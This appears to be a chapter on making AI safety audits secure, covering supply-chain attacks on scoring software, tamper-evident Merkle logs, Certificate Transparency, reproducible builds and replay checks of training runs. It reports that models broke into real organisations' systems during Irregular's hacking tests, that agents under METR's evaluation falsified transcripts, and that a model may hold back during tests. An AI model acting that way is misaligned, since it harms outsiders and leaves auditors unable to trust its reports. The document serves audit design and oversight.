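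The malicious scanner was available for about three hours and the redirected labels for about twelve. On March 22, the attacker used stolen credentials for another download service to publish two more malicious versions. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, Trivy team member itaysk (2026) apologised and wrote that the team had "failed to adequately protect its supply chain".

Users who had specified the add-on by its hash rather than its version label were mostly safe. But copies of the add-on from before April 2025 fetched a second Trivy tool by label, so a user could have the right hash for the add-on and still run malicious code from the second tool. An auditor's list of approved hashes therefore has to include everything its scoring software downloads.

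Software signatures would have given less protection than they seem to. The malicious scanner was released through Trivy's own publishing system, and GitHub's list of the attacker's files includes one labelled as a signature. The advisory recommends checking a signature's date as well as its validity, because a signature from before the attack is much better evidence that the software is genuine.

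Aqua Security says its commercial products were unaffected. The products have separate build and signing systems, and they adopt changes from the free version only after a review, which delays them. An auditor can create a similar delay by waiting a week or two before installing an update, although this also delays security fixes. The auditor also has to check hashes, because the attacker changed old versions as well as publishing new ones.

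The attacker was after passwords, and neither Aqua Security nor GitHub reports any altered scan results. But someone with the same control over a scoring program could change the outcome of every audit that used it, without breaking into any auditor's systems. Suppose an attacker alters a popular program so that it records half of all harmful answers as refusals. An assistant that helps attackers 8% of the time would then pass the hospital's test in about 79% of audits, instead of the 18% calculated earlier. A second auditor who used the same program would probably make the same mistake.

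The auditor can catch this with little effort by adding answers that people have already scored by hand. Ten answers known to be harmful would expose the altered program in all but about one case in a thousand. These added answers should look like the others, and the auditor should keep the provider's identity off the scoring machine, since an attacker may want to help only one provider.

### What went wrong at Irregular

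An auditor's systems can also endanger people not involved in the audit. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during hacking tests run by the testing firm Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The tests should have run on a closed network of invented companies, but the network was connected to the internet.

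Anthropic and Irregular had not agreed on how the test was set up. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines provided it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" and says that neither company knew about the open connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says the access was unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. A tester therefore has to settle with the client whether each test will be offline. Irregular now plans a clearer process for recording each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

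Nobody caught the mistake before the tests began. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Irregular had also given an invented company a name that matched a real website, and its background check missed the match. It plans to repeat such checks before each run, because people register new names all the time. A simpler solution is to use web addresses ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, a model that sees such an address may realise it is being tested and behave differently.

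Monitoring also failed on both sides. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only on July 24, during a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a different break-in. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. A test that is meant to be offline needs only an alarm for any connection to an outside address. Irregular says real break-ins are hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, but this alarm would not need to recognise attacks, as software that looks for suspicious behaviour does.

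Time pressure may have contributed. Irregular says the typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours for evaluations that involve at least thousands of simulations. A provider that wants careful checks has to leave time for them in its release schedule.

The three AI companies used the same tester, so its mistake affected all of them. OpenAI's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the same combination of an open connection and an invented name that matched a real one. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* adds that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer. Irregular says the industry needs better ways to share information about incidents, and that companies should agree in advance on how to share transcripts.

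Irregular's account gives outsiders little to check. It omits the total number of incidents, the dates for the fixes and the names of the people responsible for them, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the site that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". When the UK's AI Security Institute had incidents in its own tests, it named the models, counted the incidents, gave detection times and promised an independent review.

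The security assessment that Hurel and colleagues recommend might have found the open connection. But the eight dangers in their framework don't include a test that accidentally harms outsiders, so an assessor working only from that list could have missed the connection. The contract for a hacking test should specify which addresses the model may reach, who checks this before each run, who watches the connection and who can stop the test.

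### Priorities for a small auditor

An auditor with little money should start with measures that need more discipline than equipment. A sensible order would be:

1. Hold less. Study weights on site, delete client data when the contract allows, and close every account on the last day of the audit. An intruder can't steal what isn't there.
2. Cut the test machines off from the internet, and try to reach an outside website from each of them before every run. This takes minutes and protects people who never agreed to take part. If a test needs the internet, allow only listed addresses.
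3. Give every employee a hardware login key and access only to their own audits. One stolen password then opens much less.
4. Keep the signing key offline and require two people to approve each certificate.
5. Fix the scoring software by hash, including everything it downloads, and test it with answers scored by hand.

An auditor can put off round-the-clock monitoring and a private data centre, but until it can afford them, it should turn down any job that requires it to keep a leading model's weights in its own office.

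## Keeping records that cannot be altered unnoticed

An auditor that takes all these precautions may still find an intruder in its network, and its clients will want to know whether the intruder changed any results. DigiNotar's investigators could not fully answer a similar question, because the intruder had been able to edit the logs. No software can stop someone with full control of a computer from rewriting its files, but an auditor can keep its records so that any later change produces a mismatch that outsiders can find. Computer scientists call such a record a tamper-evident log.

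### What the log should contain

A stranger should be able to work out from the log how the auditor reached its verdict. For the hospital's assistant, the log would contain the following.

| Record | Example | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The signed list of hashes for version 4.2, including its filters and tools | Whether the auditor tested the system named on the certificate |
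| Test version | Hashes of the question set and the scoring program | Whether either changed partway through |
| Settings | System prompt, permitted tools, time of each attempt | Whether someone else could repeat the attempt |
| Raw outputs | Every answer and command in full, before anyone scores it | Whether the scores are right |
| Scores | Attempt 61 gave an attacker usable help | Whether the total on the certificate adds up |
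| Exceptions | Attempt 73 stopped when a server failed, and the tester repeated it | Whether testers tended to repeat attempts that went badly |
| Decisions | Two reviewers disagreed about attempt 61, and the head of testing counted it as harmful | Who made each judgement, and why |

Exceptions are the easiest of these to abuse. Suppose the assistant gives harmful help in 8 of 100 attempts, and the limit is 5. If a tester blames three of the eight on server faults and repeats them, there is a 78% chance that all three repeats will be harmless and the assistant will pass. The log can't show whether the faults were real, but it would show that all three repeats followed harmful answers, which a reviewer could question.

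The auditor should also log its test plan before the first attempt. If the auditor secretly ran the whole test five times and kept the best result, the same assistant's chance of passing would rise from about 18% to about 63%. A logged plan for one test of 100 attempts wouldn't prevent this, but anyone who compared the plan with the provider's server records would notice that the servers had received 500 questions.

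### A chain of hashes

The simplest tamper-evident log is a chain, in which each new link depends on everything before it. A toy log might have eight entries with the hashes 12, 45, 7, 88, 31, 64, 19 and 53. It combines two hashes by doubling the first, adding three times the second, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97.

The first link in the chain is 12. Combining it with the second entry, whose hash is 45, gives 2 × 12 + 3 × 45 = 159, which leaves a remainder of 62 when divided by 97. Combining 62 with the third entry gives 48, and combining 48 with the fourth gives 69. If someone later edits the second entry and its hash becomes 46, the links from there on become 65, 54 and 81. Anyone who wrote down the 69 will see that the records have changed. The auditor therefore only has to send the latest link to someone outside the firm, perhaps every evening, to make later changes to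 any of the entries so far detectable.

With the toy rule, a forger could edit two entries so that the changes cancel out. SHA-256, which many real logs use, has no known weakness of this kind.

Chains are slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain, the auditor has to supply a hash for every entry after it, so that the reader can recompute the links. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving one entry is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a chain. Their own tree-based design took 3 KB.

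### From a chain to a tree

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one number is left. The calculation below uses the same eight entries and the same toy rule.

| Entries covered | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 × 12 + 3 × 45 = 159 | 62 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 × 7 + 3 × 88 = 278 | 84 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 × 31 + 3 × 64 = 254 | 60 |
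| 7 and 8 | 2 × 19 + 3 × 53 = 197 | 3 |
| 1 to 4 | 2 × 62 + 3 × 84 = 376 | 85 |
| 5 to 8 | 2 × 60 + 3 × 3 = 129 | 32 |
| 1 to 8 | 2 × 85 + 3 × 32 = 266 | 72 |

The last number, 72, is the root. The auditor signs it and publishes it along with the number of entries.

Suppose the hospital disputes the result of attempt 6, and the auditor shows it that entry. The hospital computes the entry's hash, 64, and wants to know whether this entry was in the log all along. The auditor sends three more hashes: 31 for entry 5, 3 for entries 7 and 8, and 85 for entries 1 to 4. The hospital then does three calculations:

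1. It combines 31 and 64 and gets 60.
2. It combines 60 and 3 and gets 32.
3. It combines 85 and 32 and gets 72, which matches the published root.

If the auditor had edited the entry so that its hash was 65, the hospital would have calculated 90 and known that something was wrong. The hospital could make this check without seeing the other seven entries.

Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by one hash. Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ is 8, and a million need 20 because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof for a million entries is 640 bytes, short enough for the auditor to print on the back of the certificate. The documentation for the logging program Quipu-Log also gives the 640-byte figure.

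Keeping such a log takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype added 1,750 entries a second using one processor core, so it could have logged 10,000 test results in about six seconds.

### Proving that the log has only grown

The root changes whenever the auditor adds an entry, so a reader with an old root needs a way to tell honest additions from edits. In the example, on Monday the log had six entries and a root of 59, which comes from combining 85 (entries 1 to 4) with 60 (entries 5 and 6). By Tuesday it had eight entries and a root of 72.

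To prove that it has only added entries, the auditor sends the hashes 85, 60 and 3. The reader combines 85 and 60 and gets Monday's root, 59. The reader then combines 60 and 3 to get 32, and 85 and 32 to get Tuesday's root, 72. The same 85 and 60 went into both roots, so the first six entries haven't changed. If the auditor had edited entry 6 overnight, the hash for entries 5 and 6 would be 63, and the first calculation would give 68 instead of 59.

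*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of web certificates, gives a formula for the maximum size of such a proof. For a log of a million entries, the maximum is 21 hashes.

These protections work only if somebody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log operator who knows that nobody will check a new entry can alter it undetected. Their design assumes at least one honest checker who keeps the old roots and compares them with the new ones.

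### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest auditor could keep two logs. It could show a regulator the true log, whose root is 72, and show the hospital a version with entry 6 edited, whose root is 90. Each log would only ever grow, so each reader's checks would pass. The regulator and the hospital would discover the fraud only if they compared roots, and they may not know of each other.

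Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can evade their checks in this way, and that users must therefore trust each operator. The usual solution now is to add witnesses, which are independent parties that remember the last root they saw from a log. When the operator publishes a new root, each witness requests proof that entries have only been added to the log, and countersigns the root if the proof is valid. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers can protect themselves by requiring countersignatures from a minimum number of witnesses.

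An honest witness that has signed 72 as the root for eight entries will refuse to sign 90 for the same eight. But the auditor could take 72 to some witnesses and 90 to others, so that no witness sees both. The minimum number of signatures therefore has to be high enough that any two groups of signers overlap. If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, two groups share at least 2q − n members, and every shared member would have to be dishonest for both versions to get enough signatures.

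| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed to approve two versions | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If only two of five witnesses must approve a version, the auditor could get both versions approved even if all five are honest. Requiring four of the five is reasonable for an AI scheme, since a certificate can wait a day if two witnesses are offline.

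Witnesses see roots and proofs but not test results, so a regulator, an insurer, a university and a rival auditor could all act as witnesses without learning anything about the auditor's clients. A new scheme might not have to recruit its own witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* says witnesses can serve almost any log, and lists several logs that one network has already covered, including logs of Android software and of packages for the Go programming language. It also says that a witness can't judge whether a log's contents are legitimate, so someone who knows the field has to read the entries.

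### How Certificate Transparency works

The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates. In 2011, DigiNotar's intruder could use a false Google certificate for weeks because Google had no way of knowing it existed. According to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs some of the logs, that attack motivated their introduction.

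A new certificate usually goes through these steps:

1. The certificate authority sends the details of the certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the certificate and gives it to the website.
4. A visitor's browser looks for timestamps from at least two logs. Many browsers refuse the certificate if they don't find them.
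5. The website's owner, or a company working for it, searches the logs for certificates that it didn't ask for.

Under this system, browsers would have refused the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless he had logged it, and if he had, Google could have found it the same day.

The fourth step gives certificate authorities a reason to take part, because customers won't pay for a certificate that browsers refuse. AI certificates have no equivalent yet. A forger could leave a false certificate out of the log, and a hospital that didn't look for proof of logging would accept it. An insurer could change this by refusing to cover an AI system unless its certificate comes with a proof from a recognised log.

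Web browsers accept a promise that an entry will be added to a log, because waiting for proof would delay the visitor. Newer kinds of log require the reader to check proof that the entry is present, according to Valsorda, a programmer who added one to a server for encryption keys. A hospital has time to check that proof too.

The hospital should get the proof from the provider, who can attach it to the certificate. If the hospital had to ask the log, the log's operator would learn which products it was considering. Browsers, which *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) calls "part-time auditors", face a similar privacy problem because asking a log about a website's certificate reveals that the user has visited that site. *RFC 9162* allows websites to provide the proof with their certificates too.

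The logs have also proved useful for unplanned purposes. Ferry and Valadon (2026), in *Private Key Leaks*, use them to match private keys leaked online with the corresponding certificates.

### An exposed key at DigiCert

On May 2, 2020, attackers broke into the servers behind CT2, one of several logs run by the certificate authority DigiCert. They exploited a flaw in Salt, a program for managing many servers at once. Böck reports in *Private Key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency Log Compromised* that attackers were exploiting the flaw widely at the time.

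Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, reported the break-in on DigiCert's behalf the next day. The server that managed the log was open to the public internet, which he said Salt had required when DigiCert set up the log. The attackers could have used that server to obtain the key that signed the log's timestamps. He thought they hadn't noticed the key, because they made their presence obvious by running other programs on the machines. But he couldn't prove they hadn't taken it, so he asked browser makers to stop trusting the log.

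With the key, an attacker could have signed timestamps for false certificates without adding the certificates to the log, so site owners searching the log would not have found them. Chrome limited the damage by requiring timestamps from more than one log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, announced that Chrome would retire the log, and that every certificate with a timestamp from it also had at least one from another log in good standing. He wrote that Chrome treats almost every log failure as deliberate because it can't distinguish accidents from attacks.

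Chrome still accepted the log's old timestamps as one of the two that a certificate needed. Rejecting them would have made millions of certificates fail. Chrome even accepted timestamps from roughly the first day after the break-in. When a reader questioned this, O'Brien replied that an earlier cut-off would not have made users safer, because the other log protected them either way.

A scheme for AI certificates can copy this by requiring proofs from two logs that different organisations run on separate systems. If each log has a 2% chance of losing its key in any year, and the losses are independent, the chance that both will lose their keys in the same year is 0.04%.

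### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 to look up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. All of them appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not find out until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

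Fina had issued the certificates to test its own systems and had entered the wrong addresses, a spokesperson said in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. The spokesperson added that the private keys never left Fina's control and that Fina destroyed them immediately. Cloudflare could not confirm that, but saw no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Besides obtaining the keys, an attacker would have had to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1 from a device that trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

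Cloudflare sells the kind of monitoring that should have caught this, but by its own account it failed in three ways. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare was watching too many names and certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters. It also hadn't turned on alerts for some of its own sites because so many of the alerts were unhelpful.

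Outsiders noticed first, and one raised the matter on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through the company's official channel over the next two days, and acted only after a message appeared on a public mailing list on September 3. Fina had already revoked nine of the certificates, some within minutes of issuing them, and it revoked the other three the next morning.

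Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and those programs would still have accepted them.

An AI auditor would find monitoring much easier, because it might issue only a few certificates a month. One employee could compare the public log with the auditor's own files every morning and spot a certificate that nobody at the firm had approved. This employee should not be someone who signs certificates. Providers have a reason to watch for certificates that use their names, and journalists or researchers could look for anything odd. A scheme should still assign monitoring to someone, because all 12 of Fina's certificates were public and nobody acted on them for a long time.

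### When the entry itself is false

In the Fina case, the logs accurately recorded Fina's statement that someone controlled 1.1.1.1, but the statement was false. A log can show that an entry has been there since a certain date and that nobody has changed it, but not that the entry is true. If a bribed tester or a tampered scoring program records a harmful answer as a refusal, the tree will protect that false score like any other entry.

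The system under test may also falsify its own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents under test had made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

An auditor should keep its records somewhere the tested system can't reach. If the assistant runs commands on a test machine, a separate machine should log the commands actually run, rather than relying on the assistant's own report or on files it can edit. The recording machine should only accept new entries, and nobody working on the test should have a login that can change or delete old ones. It should also hash each entry as it arrives and send a new root to the witnesses every few minutes.

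An intruder who takes over the recording machine can still falsify every later entry. Earlier entries are safe only if a root that covers them is already stored off-site. Sending out a new root every ten minutes limits undetected changes to the last ten minutes of earlier records, whereas with a weekly root the intruder could change several days of test results without the log proving it.

After a break-in, investigators can check for tampering by comparing two records. The provider's servers can log a hash of every answer they send, and the auditor can log a hash of every answer it receives. If the two lists differ, someone has changed or lost an answer, and the mismatch shows which one. Comparing the hashes would not expose a provider that changed an answer before hashing it, so the auditor still needs canary queries or its own copy of the model. It also would not help if the provider and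 the auditor colluded.

### Public hashes and private records

Publishing the whole log would let anyone check the audit, but it would also do harm. The transcripts of a cyber-misuse test may contain working attacks, and the settings might reveal the provider's trade secrets. Once public, the questions would be useless for the next audit.

The auditor can avoid most of this by publishing only hashes. Sigsum, a free system, already works this way, with public logs that accept only signed checksums, which are hashes with a digital signature (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). The auditor would keep the full records and publish a hash of each day's work. If a dispute arose two years later, the auditor could show the relevant records to a court or regulator, who would check them against the hash published on the day of the test.

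Publishing only hashes can still leak information. An outsider could work out a short entry, such as a score, by hashing guesses until one matched, so the auditor should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, as with the commitments described earlier. Timing can also leak information. If the public log showed that an audit of a company had begun in March and no certificate followed, readers would guess that the company had failed. Publishing one daily root that covers all the auditor's clients would hide this.

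Certificates should be public in full, because a provider can't recognise a false certificate in its name from a hash. But even a log of hashes alone can expose a stolen signing key. Sigsum's monitoring programs can alert a key's owner to each new signature made with it, so an auditor that signed three certificates in a month and saw four signatures would know that one was not its own.

Hospitals get less from this arrangement than regulators do. A hospital can confirm that the records existed on the day of the test, but it can't read them, so it has to rely on someone else to judge whether the testing was any good. The scheme should give a named body the right to open the records and require it to inspect a random sample each year. If the auditor doesn't know which audits the body will choose, it has to keep all its records in order.

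The auditor could also destroy the private records, and the public hash would then prove only that something was missing. To guard against this, the auditor can leave an encrypted copy with an outside lawyer or archive at the end of each audit. Storage limits and privacy law may eventually require the auditor to delete some records. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to label entries in the tree so the operator can delete old ones under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. An auditor might agree to delete ordinary transcripts after five years but keep every harmful answer, every exception and every decision for as long as anyone might still sue over the certificate.

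## Repeating the audit independently

If the first auditor has kept its records intact, a second auditor can use them to check the verdict. It can rescore the stored answers, rerun the same tests on the model, or test the same claim by another method.

Suppose the hospital's certificate says that the assistant gave an attacker usable help in 3 of 100 attempts. The second auditor can re-score the audit by reading the 100 stored transcripts and counting the harmful answers without seeing the first auditor's scores. It can re-run the audit by putting the same 100 questions to version 4.2 with the same settings. It can also test the claim by another method, such as giving professional hackers a week to get help from the assistant in any way they like.

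| Repetition | What the second auditor needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring the stored answers | Transcripts and scoring rules | Wrong or altered scores, bad arithmetic, a faulty scoring program | False transcripts, weak or leaked questions |
| Re-running the same tests | The model, the questions and the settings | Invented transcripts, a lucky run presented as typical | Weak or leaked questions, a model that holds back in every test |
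| Testing the claim by another method | The model and enough skill to design a new test | Weak or leaked questions, abilities that the first test didn't draw out | Anything that misleads both methods, such as a provider that alters answers to every auditor |

Re-scoring the original transcripts takes the least effort. At ten minutes per transcript, it takes about two working days, and nobody needs new access to the model. The result is also the easiest to interpret. Both auditors read the same text, so if the second counts eight harmful answers where the certificate records three, someone misjudged or altered some of the scores. In a re-run, the number could rise from three to eight by chance.

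A different method can produce a different result even if the first auditor did everything right. The hackers may succeed where 100 fixed questions failed, and the certificate would still describe the original test accurately. But the hospital cares about real attackers, who won't limit themselves to the auditor's questions.

### Reproducible software builds

Programmers already use independent repetition to check software. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source program, but most people install a compiled file, translated from that code by a computer. Reading the source doesn't reveal whether someone added malicious code during the translation. Reproducible Builds (2026) is a project that aims to let several independent parties repeat the translation and compare the results.

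A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce an identical file, down to the last bit. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports the results of repeating the build process of Debian, a large free operating system, as closely as possible. In May 2026, 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next version were reproducible. In a harder test that deliberately varies the build conditions, Reproducible Builds got identical results for 95.4% of packages.

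Large Linux distributions used to encourage reproducibility without enforcing it, as *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) noted. In May, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian now keeps a new package out of its next version if nobody can reproduce it, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. A follow-up message, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), accepts that some packages will need exceptions.

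Most mismatches have innocent causes. Levsen lists timestamps first, because many programs record when they were built. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from the Nix software collection and traced about 15% of the mismatches to these timestamps.

A strict comparison can therefore reject a lot of good software. Reproducible Builds describes a study of popular Python packages in which only 15.4% of rebuilds made with one tool and 19.1% made with another exactly matched the published file. The researchers then wrote rules for deciding when two files are equivalent. Under these rules, 60.2% and 78.9% of rebuilds from equivalent source code passed, respectively. The designers of an AI scheme also have to decide which differences matter, and should do so before anyone sees the results.

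Repetition also gets harder with time. Reproducible Builds reports that researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had previously reproduced. They could still build only 83%, mostly because software the apps needed had disappeared. Of those, 94% still matched. The hospital's audit would face an equivalent problem if the provider retired version 4.2 and deleted it. The audit contract should require the provider to keep a copy for as long as anyone may rely on the certificate.

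Levsen points out that insecure software remains insecure when someone reproduces it perfectly. Similarly, a second auditor can repeat a bad test and get the same misleading score.

### Why the same AI test gives different results

A re-run of an AI test will rarely match the original word for word. Auditors can remove the randomness in a model's word choice by setting its "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely word. The answers can still differ because of the same rounding that complicates zero-knowledge proofs.

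When a computer rounds every result, the order of additions can change the answer. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the hardware and the server's load. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows how this can change a model's choice of words. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it chose "know". In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

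Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For one model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME'24, a 30-question maths exam, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. On a set of 500 maths questions, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones reduced these standard deviations to 0 and 0.12 points. An auditor can therefore make a re-run more consistent by using more questions or more precise arithmetic.

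The auditor has less control over a test on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature zero. The main reason, according to a passage Willison quotes, is that the batch size changes with the number of people using the service. Special software can keep the answers consistent, but it runs more slowly. In one test, the work took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a summary of the article on OpenAI's community forum.

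The hospital's assistant also writes and runs programs, which makes its results more variable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents to fix software. The success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points.

The test machine can also affect an audit's result. If it has too little memory, for example, a program may crash before the assistant finishes its attack, and the assistant will look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a difference of 6 percentage points in scores on a coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has recalibrated limits on time, processing power and memory for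 its tasks, partly to reduce this kind of noise. An audit log should record all three limits so that a second auditor can use the same ones.

### How large a difference counts as disagreement

Some difference between the two audits' results is normal, so the auditors should agree in advance on how much would be too much. Otherwise, a provider that dislikes the second result can dismiss any difference as noise, and a competitor can claim the same difference is evidence of fraud.

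Suppose the pass rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant gives no usable help, and the certificate requires at least 95%. The first auditor finds 97% in 100 attempts, and the second finds 92%. The assistant has passed one audit and failed the other, but this may still be chance. If each auditor makes n independent attempts and the true pass rate is p, their results should differ by no more than about

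1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

in 95% of cases. The auditors don't know the true pass rate beforehand, so they can use the required 95%. With 100 attempts each, the formula gives 1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 0.060, or 6 percentage points. The difference of 5 points is within that margin, so it doesn't show that either auditor made a mistake.

With 1,000 attempts each, the margin falls to 1.9 points. If the results were still 97% and 92%, the auditors would have to find out why they differed.

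A wide margin also protects dishonest auditors. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate is 92%, and a bribed auditor reports 97%. A second auditor with 100 attempts would get a result more than 6 points below the reported rate only about 28% of the time. With 1,000 attempts and the smaller margin, the second auditor would almost always expose the false report. Re-scoring the original 100 transcripts could also expose it, provided the bribed auditor had changed only the scores.

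The formula leaves out differences in hardware and settings. To allow for some of these, the first auditor can repeat its test several times on different machines and measure how much the results vary. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two honest runs should differ by more than about 4.2 points only 5% of the time. Before the second test begins, the auditors should log this margin and what they will do if the results differ by more, such as running a third test and delaying the certificate.

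### Replaying a training run

A second party can also repeat part of a model's training. Suppose the hospital pays the provider to fine-tune the assistant, which means training it further on the hospital's own paperwork. The provider could skip some of the work and still deliver a plausible model. Repeating the whole training run would expose this, but the hospital would in effect pay for the training twice.

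ReplayAudit, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, presented in November, repeats only parts of the run:

1. **Commit.** The client and provider agree on the starting model, the data and the training settings, and publish hashes that fix them.
2. **Train.** The provider commits to a record of every training step. It also saves the complete state of the training at regular intervals, such as every five steps.
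3. **Seal.** After the last step, the provider publishes hashes that cover all the records and the finished model.
4. **Draw random checks.** A public source of random numbers then determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. **Replay.** For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last saved state before it, repeats the training from there and compares the result with the record.

As with test questions, the draw has to come after the seal, or the provider could do only the chosen steps properly.

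Suppose the provider falsified 5 of 200 steps, and the auditor checks 10 at random. The chance that the first false step is not among the 10 is 190/200. If it isn't, the chance for the second is 189/199, and so on. The chance that all five escape is

190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 × 186/196 = 0.77

The auditor therefore has only a 23% chance of choosing at least one false step. To raise this to 90%, it has to check 74 steps, more than a third of the run.

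The chance of checking a step that the provider skipped or falsified depends heavily on how many such steps there are. If the provider skips 50 of the 200 steps to save money, 10 checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it falsifies a single step, 10 checks have a 5% chance of including it, and the auditor would need 180 checks for a 90% chance.

These figures count only the chosen steps. Each replay also covers the steps between the saved state and the chosen one, and may reveal a false step there. For one arrangement of five false steps, with a saved state every five steps, Xia and colleagues calculated that including these extra steps raises the chance of detecting a false step with 10 random checks from 23% to 55%.

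### Choosing suspicious steps

ReplayAudit tries to reduce the number of checks by looking for unusual steps. The provider's records include the model's error at each step and how much its weights changed. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these numbers are, uses about 80% of its checks on the top 15%, and chooses the other checks at random from the remaining steps.

Xia and colleagues compared this with purely random checks for three kinds of false training. Each run had 100 steps, and they used the fewest checks that gave a 90% chance of choosing a false step.

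| What the provider did wrong | Random checks | Guided checks | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the learning rate four times too high at five steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Made the learning rate four times too high at ten steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Skipped the weight updates at five steps | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each step, so several of the steps with a wrong rate stood out. None of the skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, and the auditor made most of its checks in the wrong place.

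The savings depend on favourable conditions. The researchers knew where the false steps were when they set the number of checks, but a real auditor would not. They also timed all the audits on one honest training run of a small model (1.5 billion parameters). A dishonest provider could write normal-looking numbers into its records to keep false steps out of the top 15%. In a 200-step example, this raised the number of guided checks needed to 92, compared with 74 random ones. Until someone shows how to set the number of checks without knowing where the false steps are, random checks are the safer choice.

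The replay worked in a test on a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers planted two false reports and one skipped update in a 100-step run, then drew ten steps at random to check. The auditing program accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the weights were recorded as unchanged but changed in the replay. This took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

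### What ReplayAudit leaves out

ReplayAudit doesn't protect against collusion between the provider and the auditor. A bribed auditor could falsely report that every replay matched. If the random numbers are public, a second auditor can work out which steps the first should have checked and replay them, but only if the provider has kept the saved states and will share them. The prototype drew its random numbers privately, so an outsider would also have to trust the first auditor's choice of steps.

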